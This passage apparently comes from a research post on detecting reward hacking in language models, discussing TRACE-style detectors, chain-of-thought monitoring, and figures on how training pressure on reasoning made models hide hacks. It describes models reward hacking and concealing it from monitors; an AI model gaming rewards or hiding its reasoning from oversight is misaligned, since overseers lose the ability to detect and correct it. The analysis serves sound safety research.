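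In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of a response might therefore work well on one model and poorly on another. Writing out the reasoning also strengthened the signal in some of the models trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, but not in those trained only on ordinary instructions.

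### When training acts on the signal

All these results come from detectors that the policy had not trained against. Once a detector's output affects the reward, it becomes part of the observed reward, and the impossibility results apply to the combined score. The record can't show which responses are wrong among those that both the verifier and the detector accept.

A penalty also changes which hacks are rewarded. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average and hacks earn 1. If developers subtract 1 whenever the agent mentions a hack in its reasoning, those hacks earn 0, but unmentioned hacks still earn 1. Training then favours unmentioned hacks over honest work. The detector may then flag fewer hacks even if the agent hacks more often.

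Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a detector used in training would have to withstand a policy optimised against it. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector had already failed to do so when they made its output part of the reward. Wang and colleagues expect TRACE to fail in the same way but have not tested this. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that strong training pressure on written reasoning led models to hide their intentions.

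Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates the effect of such pressure from an existing run in which training had acted on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

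If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Google could tell that it had not fallen because it also examined the solutions.

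In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Developers can instead use a detector to decide which models to keep. Suppose half of 100 training runs produce a model that hacks, and a detector catches 90% of those models with no false alarms. Discarding the flagged models leaves 50 that don't hack and 5 that do, so the share that hack falls from 50% to 9%. None of these models was trained on the detector's output, but if developers keep changing the training method until the detector stops flagging models, they may end up with a method that produces hacks the detector misses.

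Training can also make hacks easier to notice. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Turpin and colleagues (2025) that reduced the number of undetected hacks by teaching models to say when they are using a hack.

Written reasoning can become less informative even if nobody penalises it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls this control and the ability to reason without writing imperfect measures of how well monitoring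 will work, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for overseeing the most advanced models.

This trend would also affect TRACE. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out the steps will earn the reward very early in its reasoning, whether or not it cheats. Classifiers on activations don't depend on written reasoning, but they still need examples of the kind of hacking developers want to catch.
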